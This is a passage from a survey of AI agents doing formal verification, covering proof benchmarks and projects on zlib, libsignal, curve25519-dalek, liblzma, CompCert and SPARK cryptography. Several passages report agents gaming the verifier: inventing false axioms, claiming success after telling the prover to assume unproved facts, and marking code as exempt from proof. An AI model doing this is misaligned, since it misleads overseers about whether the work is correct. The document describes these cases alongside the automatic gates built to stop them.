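Li and colleagues used all three benchmarks but supplied the specifications, so Goedel-Code-Prover only had to write the proofs. CLEVER and AlgoVeri come without programs, so they had GPT-5.2 write the programs and then checked these by hand. Goedel-Code-Prover proved 68.8% of VERINA, 54.0% of CLEVER and 62.3% of AlgoVeri. The best general model, GPT-5.3-Codex, proved 23.6% of CLEVER and less than 20% of each of the others, but it had to produce each proof in one pass, without feedback from Lean. The comparison is therefore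 better evidence for the value of search and feedback than for the ability of the small model.

The search for counterexamples showed that 47 of the 427 theorems were false and could not be proved, because either the program or the specification was wrong. Excluding them raises Goedel-Code-Prover's overall score from 62% to about 70%. Later researchers often count a task as resolved if a system proves either the theorem or its negation. By that measure, EasyProver resolved all of VERINA and AlgoVeri, and 79% of the 143 CLEVER tasks that worked with its version of Lean.

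EasyProver also resolved 597 of 600 tasks in NTP4VC, a collection of logical conditions from industrial software verification. The models in the benchmark's original study had proved at most 3% with eight attempts each.

| Benchmark | The model receives | Problems | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | program and specification | over 750 | 68% | 89% for one model, 96% pooled |
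| vericoding | specification | 12,504 | 82% Dafny, 44% Verus, 27% Lean | – |
| VERINA (proof task) | program and specification | 189 | 4.9% | 100% proved or refuted |
| CLEVER (proof task) | program and specification | 161 | 54.0% | 79% of 143 proved or refuted |
| AlgoVeri (proof task) | program and specification | 77 | 62.3% | 100% proved or refuted |
| NTP4VC | logical condition | 600 | at most 3% | 99.5% proved or refuted |
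| VeriContest (proof task) | program and specification | 946, later 1,007 | 13.95% | 100%, in Lean |
| AEGIS | program and specification | 2,000 sampled | 52.7% | – |

VeriContest, published in May 2026, is a set of programming-competition problems in Rust with expert-reviewed specifications. GPT-5.5 scored highest on the proof task, with 13.95% in a single attempt. By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had restated the specifications for their own tool and proved all 1,325 resulting theorems in Lean. The run took about 35 hours, with a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per proof, and 71% of the proofs passed their first official check.

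These two scores differ in the model, the proof language and the number of tries, so the researchers also ran the original Verus task with Claude Opus 5.5. They chose the 50 problems with the longest known proofs and allowed up to ten attempts at each, returning the errors after every attempt. Opus proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. This is the clearest measurement of how much retrying with the errors helps, since the model and the task stayed the same.

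The choice of model no longer matters much on problems of this kind. On a sample of ten theorems, most current models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved all or nearly all of them. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older small model, proved none, but its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at every setting except the lowest.

Ganguly and colleagues thought the existing tests had become too easy, so they built AEGIS, a pipeline that generates new ones. An agent writes Rust solutions to problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice, and a tool translates them into Lean. A separate agent writes theorems about the solutions, so the prover can't choose easy ones. With 30 minutes per theorem, EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 sampled theorems. It did best on theorems about edge cases (84.1%) and worst on explicit contracts (31.0%), which state what a function requires and guarantees.

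That result is hard to reconcile with a perfect score on VeriContest in the same month. Both teams took competition-style problems in Rust, used related tools to translate them into Lean, and had strong Claude models write the proofs. Time is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, since nine in ten of Asymptotic's proofs took under nine minutes. The source of the theorems may matter more. Every main problem in VeriContest came with a proof, so its theorems were known to be provable. An AI agent wrote the AEGIS theorems, and although the researchers removed those that random testing refuted, some of the 943 unresolved ones may still be false. Others are probably hard to prove. One requires only a proof that a 66-line merge sort always finishes without an error, but the program has eight loops whose positions in the list depend on one another. Until someone runs both systems on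 both sets, 52.7% is better treated as a lower bound for one system than as the limit of what AI can prove.

### Weak specifications, leaked answers and small programs

A high acceptance rate means little if the specification is weak. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier pipeline in which a model writes each program in Dafny and a tool then converts it to Python. With Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked little more than that they terminate and never read outside a list. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge that this last figure is too strict a measure of quality, because a model can also write a good postcondition directly into the program.

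Benchmarks that supply a specification avoid this problem, but they leave out writing the specification, which is one of the hardest parts of the job. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote correct programs for 92.18% of the problems and adequate specifications for 48.31%. It produced the specification, program and proof together for only 5.29%. Vempaty and colleagues built a seven-agent system that reached 7.79% on the LeetCode part of the benchmark, and 14.8% of the programs it had verified there still failed hidden tests. Both results may well be out of date, since they come from older models than the ones that solved the proof task, but the near-perfect scores of October 2026 are for proofs alone.

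Leaked answers are a smaller worry here than in most AI testing, because a memorised proof is still valid, but they make a score less informative about new software. DafnyBench draws on public code, and VeriContest's Verus proofs have been online since May 2026, before the release of Opus 5.5. Serbanuta and colleagues point out that no Lean proofs of their theorems existed, though a model might have remembered an invariant from the Verus version. Li and colleagues searched their training data for overlap with the three benchmarks and found two suspicious pairs among 427 tasks, neither of which would have revealed a proof. The AEGIS theorems were new, although the programming problems behind them were public.

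The most serious limit is the size and kind of the programs. Most are single functions of a few dozen lines that take some data and return an answer. AEGIS excludes hash tables, which are among the most common data structures in ordinary software, and programs that keep state between calls. Asymptotic's researchers had to rewrite parts of 27 problems because their tools could not handle features such as hash tables, text characters or floating-point numbers. *P³* builds its benchmark from real GitHub libraries, which should be closer to ordinary work. Serbanuta and colleagues say they do not yet know how much of their result carries over to their customers' code, where someone has to write the specification from scratch.

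## Case studies: proving existing software without rewriting it

Most working software has no specification, which is one reason Fisher and colleagues advised against verifying existing code. In 2026, four projects tried to verify libraries that people already use. Anthropic took its specifications from existing tests, and Google DeepMind took them from the security goals of a messaging protocol. Two smaller teams started from requirements that people had written by hand. Anthropic and Google DeepMind proved properties of machine code, while the smaller teams proved properties of source code.

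### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic carried out the largest of the four projects with Theorem, a formal-methods company. They started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source libraries. Each library there has one or more harnesses, which are small programs that take a block of bytes from the fuzzer and pass it to the library. For a compression library, a harness might look like this:

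```
harness(data)
  packed   := compress(data)
  unpacked := decompress(packed)
  if unpacked differs from data then abort
  exit normally
```

The fuzzer runs the harness on millions of inputs and reports any that make it crash or abort. So the library's developers had already stated a requirement, perhaps without thinking of it as one: the harness should exit normally whatever the data. Anthropic's team turned this into a theorem:

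> For every input under 64 MB, the compiled harness, run on the modelled machine, exits normally.

Nobody had to write a separate specification for each library, but the strength of each theorem depends on its harness. *Pre-QED* (2026), which calls the method OSS-Verify, gives compression as an example of a harness that checks for more than crashes. If the program above never aborts, decompression always returns the original data. A harness that only decompressed its input and discarded the result would give a much weaker theorem.

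The harness also determines which functions the program calls and in what order, and the proof covers only those calls. If a harness for a JSON parser only parses a document and then frees the memory, the proof wouldn't cover an application that uses the same library to parse a document, delete an entry and print the rest. *Pre-QED* suggests that fuzz harnesses may therefore be a poor fit for verification. That seems right for libraries that applications use in complicated ways. The limitation matters less for file parsers, where the usual danger is a malicious file and the harness exercises the code that reads it.

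The theorem is about the harness and the library compiled into a single file of RISC-V instructions. The proof works much like the one for binary search, but its loop invariants are about registers and addresses. For example, an invariant might be that a certain register always holds an address between the start and the end of the input.

RISC-V makes this easier because its instruction set is small. Leip, whose company Zellic does similar work on x86 processors, compares two versions of `strcmp`, a standard function for comparing text. The version in musl, a compact C library that Anthropic's team used, compiles to 14 RISC-V instructions with four branches. On recent x86 processors, glibc, the C library on most Linux systems, uses a version with 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

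Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq over a few weeks. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the total at 180 million lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that a typical binary had 18,000 instructions and needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or some 33 lines per instruction. The total probably includes a lot of repetition, since each binary contains its own copy of the C library functions it uses, and *Pre-QED* lists reusing proofs across shared components as future work. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion lines of Rocq, which may include proofs that Claude wrote and then discarded.

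Few people run these exact programs. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge, in a statement Leip quotes, that most users run the libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them to glibc dynamically, meaning that the program loads the C library when it starts. The proofs are good evidence about the shared source code, but the same source can behave differently on another processor. In C, a plain `char` normally holds values from 0 to 255 on RISC-V and from −128 to 127 on x86. If a library uses a `char` of input as a position in a table, a byte of 200 gives position 200 on RISC-V but −56 on x86, where the program reads memory before the start of the table. The x86 version could have this bug even if the proof for RISC-V is valid.

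Fixes for the bugs Claude found are easier to carry over to other processors. Attempting a proof exposes bugs because the agent gets stuck where the code is wrong. If a write to memory is safe only when some length is below 256, and the agent cannot prove that it is, the agent can look for an input that makes the length 256 or more. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser (CVE-2026-56132). Fixing such a bug in the source protects x86 users too, so the bugs may have been the project's most useful result in the short run. Where Claude had to change a library, though, the theorem applies only to the changed version, and anyone running the old one is no safer.

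In one case the team went beyond the harnesses. Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for that compression format. Unlike a no-crash theorem, this one requires correct output. Few libraries have such an exact public standard to prove things against. (The project also produced a verified interpreter for part of Python, but that was new software.)

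The machine model has a fixed amount of memory and runs one thread at a time. It leaves out dynamic linking and faulty hardware. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing its proofs for targets that needed no changes and its specifications for targets it could not prove, and has invited others to check the work.

### Signal's encryption in machine code

An encryption library could exit normally on every input and still reveal all its users' messages. Google DeepMind therefore needed a different kind of theorem for libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messenger's protocol. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of the protocol as implemented in compiled code.

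The protocol begins with a handshake called PQXDH, in which two people agree on a secret key. It is meant to withstand attackers who record messages now and decrypt them later with a quantum computer. A mechanism called the Triple Ratchet then keeps replacing the keys. A much simplified ratchet computes each key k from the last one with a one-way function H:

k₁ = H(k₀), k₂ = H(k₁), and so on.

A thief who steals k₂ cannot work backwards to k₁, so earlier messages stay secret. This property is called forward secrecy. The thief can still compute k₃ and every key after it. To prevent this, the two parties regularly mix in a fresh shared secret s, so that k₃ = H(k₂, s). A thief who does not know s cannot compute k₃ or any later key, so new messages are secret again. This is called post-compromise security. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved both properties for the real, more complicated protocol.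 They also proved authentication, which prevents impersonation, and the secrecy of the handshake.

Cryptographers had analysed the design of protocols like this for years. But even with a sound design, the thief could still get in if a programmer accidentally reused an old value of s. Chaudhuri and colleagues' proofs are the first to connect guarantees about a protocol with the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

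In AlphaProof Code, one agent drafts specifications in Lean under human guidance, and people approve them. A formal model describes AArch64, the 64-bit Arm instruction set that most phones use. Prover agents then write proofs without supervision, and a gatekeeper accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification.

The team gave both a symbolic and a computational proof of security. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption is perfect, so an attacker may intercept, replay and recombine messages but can decrypt them only with the right key. This works well for finding mistakes in the logic of a protocol. A computational proof treats messages as strings of bits and the attacker as any efficient program. It shows that an attacker who succeeded noticeably more often than by guessing could also solve some problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. Computational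 proofs assume less about the encryption but usually take more work.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean in four weeks. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, which people have to trust. That is only one line in 250, but it is three times as long as the C code that seL4's developers verified. Other projects can at least reuse the processor model, so nobody has to review it again for every program.

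Google's figures for the size of the proof differ. The summary of the blog post *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives "over three million lines", while *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026), published the same day, reports over six million. Schock also reports that people had to review only about 1% of the code. People have to trust 26,000 lines under either count. That would be 0.9% of three million lines but only 0.4% of 6.5 million, so the blog post's summary may use an earlier or narrower count.

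A more useful check tested whether the specification could detect real mistakes. The researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into an isolated copy of the code, and in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. This makes it less likely that the security theorem is empty. But two bugs are a very small sample, and the researchers knew about both beforehand. A larger test could introduce hundreds of small random faults and count how many of the harmful ones make the theorem false.

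The proof also covers less than the word "Signal" in the announcement suggests. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the theorem is about a harness program for one-to-one sessions and messages. It doesn't cover group chats, the phone app or the servers. As with Anthropic's harnesses, it also wouldn't cover an application that called the library differently from the harness. Signal's staff gave feedback on the method, and its chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, praised the approach.

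### Two cryptographic libraries in Rust

CryptoProver works on source code, using the automated verifier Verus. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong et al., 2026) applies it to two Rust libraries without changing any executable code. The larger test was curve25519-dalek, which Signal uses for elliptic-curve arithmetic.

This arithmetic takes place modulo P = 2²⁵⁵ − 19, so its numbers are too big for a 64-bit processor to handle in one piece. The library can store each number as five smaller ones, called limbs:

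value(a) = a₀ + 2⁵¹a₁ + 2¹⁰²a₂ + 2¹⁵³a₃ + 2²⁰⁴a₄.

A contract for addition would require value(add(a, b)) to equal value(a) + value(b), modulo P. The proof must also show that no limb overflows. An internal contract might require every input limb to be below 2⁵⁴, so that each sum is below 2⁵⁵ and fits in 64 bits. A library of this size needs many such intermediate statements, and they have to be compatible across files.

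People supplied the contracts for the library's public functions and a trusted collection of arithmetic facts. The agent, running Claude Fable 5, wrote everything in between, including the contracts for internal functions. The fixed public contracts limit the risk of letting an agent write its own specifications. If an internal contract is too weak, Verus cannot prove the functions that rely on it, and if it is too strong, Verus cannot prove the function it describes.

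CryptoProver's run took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in recorded model fees. Verus then verified all 2,031 checks in a fresh environment. The library's original developers had reported that their own proof took three people five months of focused work. The tasks differed, however, because CryptoProver was given the trusted facts and public contracts that an earlier proof had already shown to be achievable. Someone starting with an unverified library would have to produce both.

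Sun and colleagues tested an earlier version of the system on curve25519-dalek, which already had a proof. They deleted the body of every proof in the library, leaving 1,178 gaps for the agent to fill. Over 24 runs, 451 rounds and 52.2 hours, at a cost of $1,452, the agent reported closing 97.1% of the library's proof obligations. A manual audit found that 11 of its proofs relied on axioms it had invented, all but one of them false. Another five worked on their own but broke proofs elsewhere in the library.

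The invented axioms had a common fault, a missing condition. For instance, a made-up axiom might state that r equals a + b modulo P without requiring r to be the output of the addition function, so it would apply to every r, including wrong ones. In fresh sessions, the model found and proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45. Every invented axiom that the researchers traced came from a long session in which the agent kept rereading its own accumulated output.

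The rules against adding axioms and breaking neighbouring proofs had existed only as text in the prompt. An automatic check enforced a third rule, against changing the specification, and the agent never bypassed it in 451 rounds. Sun and colleagues therefore built eight automatic checks, which they call gates. One rejects any new axiom, and another verifies every edited file again. Others freeze the trusted files, stop the agent from altering the checking tools, and block it from reading the project's version history, which still contained the original proof. The system ignores the agent's own report of success.

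A human proof of curve25519-dalek already existed and may have been in the model's training data, which none of these gates can correct for. The second library, RustCrypto's chacha20, is a better test in this respect because nobody had verified it before. It implements a cipher used in Shadowsocks, a tool for getting round internet censorship. CryptoProver proved it correct against RFC 8439, the cipher's public standard, which people had translated into Verus. The proof covers the portable version of the code but not the SIMD versions, which many users run because they process several numbers at once and are faster.

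### A decompressor in C

liblzma is the compression library behind the xz tools, which ship with most Linux systems. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, proved properties of 22 functions in its decoder, out of 27 proofs they completed in all. VST is a set of tools for proving C programs correct in Rocq, using CompCert's definition of C.

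The decoder shows why memory safety takes so much reasoning. A compressed file contains ordinary bytes and instructions to copy earlier output. If the output so far is "ab", the instruction "go back 2, copy 6" extends it to "abababab". Most of the bytes it copies did not exist when the copying began, so the program has to copy them one at a time, inside a circular buffer that wraps from its last position to its first. The proof has to show that no instruction, even in a maliciously crafted file, reaches back further than the output that exists. The decoder can also run out of input at almost any point, return to its caller and resume later, so the invariants have to describe every state in which it can pause.

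For each function, people wrote or reviewed a model of what it should do, a precondition and a postcondition. Claude Code agents then wrote the proofs. If an agent concluded that a goal was unprovable, it could propose an exact change to the specification, but only a person could approve it. Another agent then applied the approved change and organised the repair of any proofs that the change broke.

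The work took 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days. The longest proof, for the function `lzma_decode`, has 183,268 lines for 338 lines of C, or about 540 lines of proof per line of program, compared with 23 in seL4's first proof. The function's macros (abbreviations that the compiler replaces with longer code) expand it to 1,934 lines, and the ratio by that count is still about 95.

Much of the difficulty was practical. Checking one file could take hours and 20 gigabytes of memory. The team built a tool that copied a single goal from a proof in progress into a separate file, so that many agents could work at once. Some goals were over 100,000 lines long, and the team had to block agents from reading them because they filled the agents' working memory. Agents also tended to mistake a slow proof for a broken tool and try to work around it. After the proofs were complete, other agents rewrote them,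 making most of the files they worked on at least 30% faster to check.

The verified code differs slightly from the code that users run. The original `lzma_decode` jumps into the middle of loops in a way that VST does not support, so the team first rewrote it as an explicit sequence of states. The proof also assumes that functions outside its scope meet their contracts. It does not show that the decoder always finishes, or that separately maintained contracts for callers and callees agree. Nor does it cover the parser for the .xz file format, its integrity checks or any of the compression code.

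The attempt exposed one kind of undefined behaviour. For empty input, the code adds zero to a null pointer and subtracts one null pointer from another, which the C standard does not define. That is little compared with the hundreds of bugs Anthropic found, but liblzma is only one library and has been heavily scrutinised since someone planted a backdoor in it in 2024. A proof of this kind would not have prevented that attack, because the attacker used the release and build process and did not need a memory error.

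### Source code or machine code

| Project | The theorem is about | Property | Time | Trusted, besides specification and checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem | RISC-V machine code | normal exit | a few weeks | models of the processor and Linux |
| AlphaProof Code | 64-bit Arm machine code | secrecy and authentication | four weeks | model of the processor |
| CryptoProver on curve25519-dalek | Rust source | full functional correctness | 11.4 hours | Rust compiler, arithmetic facts |
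| liblzma decoder | C source | memory safety, correct result if it returns | 70 days | C compiler, contracts of outside functions |

The times are not comparable, because the theorems and the starting points differ so much.

A proof about source code can use the programmer's named variables, types and visible loops, and Rust's type system already rules out many memory errors. The proof also holds for every processor if the compiler is correct. Compiling C code with CompCert would remove that condition, but Linux distributions build liblzma with ordinary compilers. Source-level tools also have to support each feature of the language. Where they don't, the code has to be rewritten, as `lzma_decode` was.

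Compilation removes most of this structure. The processor works with memory addresses and has no arrays. A program that reads one byte past the end of a buffer may get the next variable without crashing. To exclude such errors, a theorem about the machine code has to describe the boundaries of each buffer separately, or the compiler has to insert checks that stop the program.

In return, a proof about machine code doesn't depend on the compiler being correct, and the prover doesn't need a complete definition of C or Rust. Processor instructions are tedious to describe but have fewer ambiguous cases than those languages. Leip points out that one machine-code framework can handle programs from many compilers and languages, as well as hand-written assembly. Cryptographic libraries often contain such assembly, which source-level tools for C or Rust cannot analyze.

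Agents can handle the length of such proofs, but a new compiler version or even a different compiler setting can change the binary and require a new proof, even when the source is the same.

Machine-code proofs also have to be redone for each kind of processor, and x86 is the hardest of the common ones. In October 2026, Zellic and its partner V12 published what they believe is the first machine-checked proof that covers a whole run of an x86 program built with glibc. Before such a program's own code starts, glibc executes roughly ten times as many distinct instructions as musl does on RISC-V, and the proof had to cover all of glibc's.

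Their theorem holds only for one specific processor model, and only if Linux never refuses certain requests for memory. It specifies how every run ends once the program's main function has started, but does not rule out a crash during start-up. Zellic made fast progress, having started only in mid-September, but the program was still statically linked and single-threaded. Most x86 programs on people's computers are dynamically linked, and many have several threads.

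### Failure rates, threads and size

All four teams chose what to verify, and Shlyakhtun and colleagues are the most open about how they chose. They considered SQLite (a database), Lua (a programming language), Brotli (another compression library) and other projects, but rejected them because they were too large or used C features that VST does not support. They picked liblzma because it suited the tool, so their success is weak evidence of what would happen with a library picked at random.

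Anthropic's sample of 123 libraries is much broader, and too large to dismiss as a lucky choice. But OSS-Fuzz covers more than a thousand projects, and a count of successes does not give a success rate. For that, one would need the number of harnesses Claude attempted, the budget for each, and the reasons for the failures. Other teams could try newer models on the unproved specifications that Anthropic is publishing, to find out whether the obstacle was cost, program size or a false theorem. It would be better still to select libraries at random and publish the list before any agent starts work.

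The programs are also similar. Parsers, compressors and cryptographic functions take data and return an answer, with few demands on the operating system, and many have public standards. By contrast, much critical software, such as a database server or a browser, runs many threads that share memory. Two threads that take ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and with twenty steps each the number is about 138 billion. Provers avoid checking each order by looking for rules about which thread may touch which data, but existing code often follows such rules only loosely. seL4's proofs still cover only one processor core, even though its developers designed the system with proof in mind.

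The best indication for very large programs comes from a project with a looser method. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate CPython, the standard Python interpreter, into Lean. CPython has hundreds of thousands of lines of C and no precise written definition of what it should do. An agent translated each function line by line, and the researchers had the translation tested against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before any agent tried to prove anything about it. A second agent then had to approve the result.

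By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of all of CPython and 10% of the interpreter's core. The agents had written 613,318 lines of Lean with 18,898 theorems and lemmas. They had also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. So AI agents can make steady progress on a program of this size and find serious faults in it well before they finish. But the theorems are about the Lean copies, and the only evidence that those copies match the C code people run comes from testing.

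## Case studies: building or porting verified replacements

Replacing a program with a verified one means paying for both a rewrite and a proof. AI agents have already made the rewriting much cheaper. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from about 535,000 lines of the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work with a team's support, put the AI bill at about $120,000, and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

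Neither rewrite came with a proof that the new program behaves like the old one.

### What an unproved port gets wrong

Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, measured how faithful such ports are. They had agents port 40 programs from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean. The programs ranged from 258 to about 1.5 million lines and included archivers, compression libraries and build systems. The agents could read the source code and run the original, but could not see the tests used to score their work.

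When a single agent wrote each port, the ports passed 68% of the 18,642 hidden tests that the originals passed, and nine of the 40 ports passed none. The researchers' framework, Aqueduct, has three agents port each program independently, while other agents write tests and look for inputs on which the three ports disagree. Repair agents then work on the port that matches the original most closely. Aqueduct's ports passed 88% of the tests. On programs where the single agent had already got the common functions right, Aqueduct gained mostly on rare combinations of options, malformed input and exact error messages, which a proof would also have to cover.

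### Porting CompCert to Lean

A port is easier to prove correct if the original already has a proof. The CompCert compiler has one, but it is written in Rocq, so people who work in Lean cannot import it. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how one of them directed parallel agents that ported the compiler's verified core to Lean in about six weeks. The agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6 Astra. The Rocq original has 149,038 lines and the Lean version has 391,963.

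The agents could reuse the parts of CompCert that have no proof, such as the C parser and the code that prints the assembly. They translated the definitions and theorem statements from Rocq. They could also consult the old proofs, but they had to write new ones for all 4,908 items on their list because Rocq proofs depend on Rocq's tactics and libraries.

Some definitions had no direct counterpart in Lean. To describe a program that runs forever, CompCert uses an infinite record of its inputs and outputs, a kind of data that Rocq supports and Lean does not. The agents represented the record as a function instead, so that f(0) is the first event, f(1) the second, and so on. They checked on a prototype that the proofs about endless programs still worked before translating the rest.

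The project followed a fixed order of definitions and statements, then review, then proofs. An unnoticed error in a definition could have spoiled hundreds of proofs built on it. The first review found 1,091 theorem statements that had turned into `True`, which is trivial to prove. Compiling the project had not revealed this because the main file imported none of the translated modules, and Lean would have accepted `True` anyway. Review and repair went through 11 broad rounds and used about 59% of the project's 83.5 billion recorded tokens.

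Agents working without guidance then proved 90% of the outstanding items. In the remaining sessions, they found two translation errors that the reviews had missed. One error turned 1.0 into 0 when it was converted from single to double precision and then to an integer. The agents discovered it because they could not prove the theorem about the conversion, and they eventually proved that the theorem was false.

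The human director sent 1,071 messages, nearly all about organising the work. Only three gave technical direction, and an agent corrected one of those. For comparison, Wang and colleagues mention that porting Iris, another large Rocq project, took many contributors several years, mostly without AI. So agents seem to have made porting proofs take far less human work. But people had already worked out CompCert's design, its theorems and one complete set of proofs, so the six weeks are not an estimate for a new verified compiler.

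No theorem connects the two versions. The Lean proof shows that the Lean compiler is correct according to the Lean definitions of C and of the processor, but the evidence that those definitions match the originals comes from reviews and tests. In tests on 18,807 programs, the two compilers produced identical intermediate code after each of nine stages. When the researchers deliberately put errors into the stages, the comparison caught all of them.

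But these tests run the compiler and don't check the Lean definition of C. If that definition wrongly classed some ordinary programs as undefined, the theorem would not cover them, no test result would change, and only a reviewer could catch the error. In the last review of the list of theorems, 25 of the project's 166 units had no accepted result, and the director decided to go ahead anyway.

The port produces code about as fast as the original's but takes roughly twice as long to compile. On 29 small programs, GCC's code ran in about 20% less time than CompCert's. Wang and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of active work to speed up the compiled programs without losing the correctness theorem. The model cut running time by 11.7% relative to the original CompCert, a little over half of the gap to GCC. It invented three new optimisations and proved them correct, including one that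 unrolls loops. When the same model worked on the Rocq version, it cut running time by 2.3%.

That difference is weak evidence that Lean suits agents better, because there was only one run per version. The agent also tuned its changes on the programs used in the test, so other programs may gain less. Still, Fisher and colleagues attributed the low speed of verified systems mostly to the extra proof that every shortcut needs, and the agent produced several such proofs in a day.

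### New security software in SPARK

Most programs have no earlier proof to consult, but some have a public standard. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software that agents wrote and verified in SPARK, largely from such standards. Philipp works at secunet, a German security company. The collection has 77,700 lines of code and includes encryption, the TLS 1.3 protocol that protects web traffic, VPN software and a chat client. The chat client runs on a small separation kernel instead of an ordinary operating system.

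The agent starts by writing tests, then preconditions and postconditions, then the code with its loop invariants. It runs the tests and GNATprove, SPARK's verifier. If GNATprove cannot prove something, the agent has to decide whether it has found a real bug, a missing contract, a weak invariant or a limit of the solver. An instruction file, which the agent extends after each project, contains rules and worked examples. The solver failed on a few conditions, such as one about swapping rows and columns in an 8×8 grid of bits, and the agent proved these in Isabelle instead. A person chose among designs and reviewed the results but never wrote code, contracts or proof steps. (The exception is a hash map, for which a person supplied both the code and the contracts.)

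GNATprove proved all 49,280 conditions, but they differ a lot in strength:

| Software | What the proof establishes | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-2, SHA-3, AES, X25519 | computes the specified function | official test vectors |
| ML-KEM, ML-DSA, FrodoKEM and other post-quantum schemes | no run-time errors | official test vectors |
| VPN, TLS 1.3 and SSH protocols | no run-time errors | connections to established software |
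| Hash map | behaves like an abstract map | ordinary tests |

A proof of no run-time errors rules out overflows, reads outside an array and reads of uninitialized variables. None of the protocols has a proof that it follows its standard or keeps secrets.

Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less working time than comparable verification by hand. The estimate rests on one comparison, with a junior SPARK developer who had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for a similar version of FrodoKEM with a proof of no run-time errors. The agent's version needed about six hours of supervision, a factor of 40. Including code review and the work on the instruction file reduces the factor to about 20. An experienced developer would presumably have been faster, and the comparison doesn't cover stronger theorems. But even a factor of five would be a large saving, and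 the model fees for FrodoKEM, ML-KEM and the SSH prototype totalled only about €150.

The proofs failed to catch several defects. For example, FrodoKEM spreads a message over a list of numbers, and the agent's code always put two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The code passed every proof and all the official tests for that version. Only the test vectors for the larger versions revealed the mistake.

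The SSH bug was subtler. Both ends of a connection compute their encryption keys by hashing four values in a fixed order. The standard requires

key = HASH(K, H, X, session identifier),

where K is the shared secret, H is a hash of the opening exchange and X is a letter that tells the keys apart. The agent swapped H and X. GNATprove had no objection because no contract mentioned the order. The opening handshake also worked, since it depends on H alone. The first encrypted packet then failed against OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH program. Had the agent's client talked only to a server with the same code, both ends would have made the same mistake and the test would have passed.

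Neither program had a proof of functional correctness, so we can't infer much from the two bugs about how often bugs survive such a proof. A proof would only have helped if whoever wrote the theorem had read the standard correctly, and here the same agent wrote the contracts and the code, so it could have put the same misreading in both. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish machine-readable specifications alongside the prose. If the code had been checked against one for SSH, the proof would have failed because of the swapped fields.

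The agent also tried to get around the verifier. In its first version of ML-KEM, it told GNATprove to assume the facts it could not prove, and reported success. Philipp noticed and added a rule against this to the instruction file. The agent then began marking pieces of code as exempt from proof. Banning exemptions automatically would not work, because some code, such as the part that opens network connections, needs them. A person has to review each one, which reduces the time saved.

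### A compressor and a Python interpreter

The round-trip theorem for lean-zip, Kim Morrison's Lean version of zlib, can be understood without knowing how compression works. It rules out any loss of data, which is what most users care about. On its own, though, it allows a "compressor" that returns its input unchanged. It also allows a compressor and decompressor that misread the file format in the same way, so that they work together but can't read files made by other programs. The theorem also does not cover files that `compress` did not produce, including malicious ones.

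A compiled Lean program also relies on Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages its memory. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib and finding a buffer overflow in that runtime. The theorem about compression is still true, but the compiled program could write to memory it should not. CompCert4Lean depends on the same runtime, whereas the original CompCert depends on OCaml's.

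The correctness of a language interpreter can't be stated in a theorem as short as lean-zip's. Anthropic and Theorem's project generated a Rust interpreter for part of Python, with a proof in Verus that it conforms to the semantics of CPython. CPython has no precise written definition, so the proof has to rely on a newly written one, which could be wrong. OpenNET reports that, as a check, the project ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both interpreters, and the results matched in 99.95% of cases.

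The remaining programs, roughly 850, gave different results, and all were known edge cases. The match is impressive for a subset of the language. Its relevance to real Python code depends on the random generator, because the tests can't reveal disagreements about unusual combinations of features that the generator never produces.

### The old program as the specification

For most software, there is neither a proof to port nor a standard to follow, but there is a working program. Ye and colleagues use that program as the specification. Given an existing function f, the agent has to find a faster function g and prove that

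f(x) = g(x) for every input x.

Because the replacement must equal f, nobody has to write down what f is for. An agent also has no gap in the requirement to exploit, since a replacement that drops any of f's behaviour is not equal to f.

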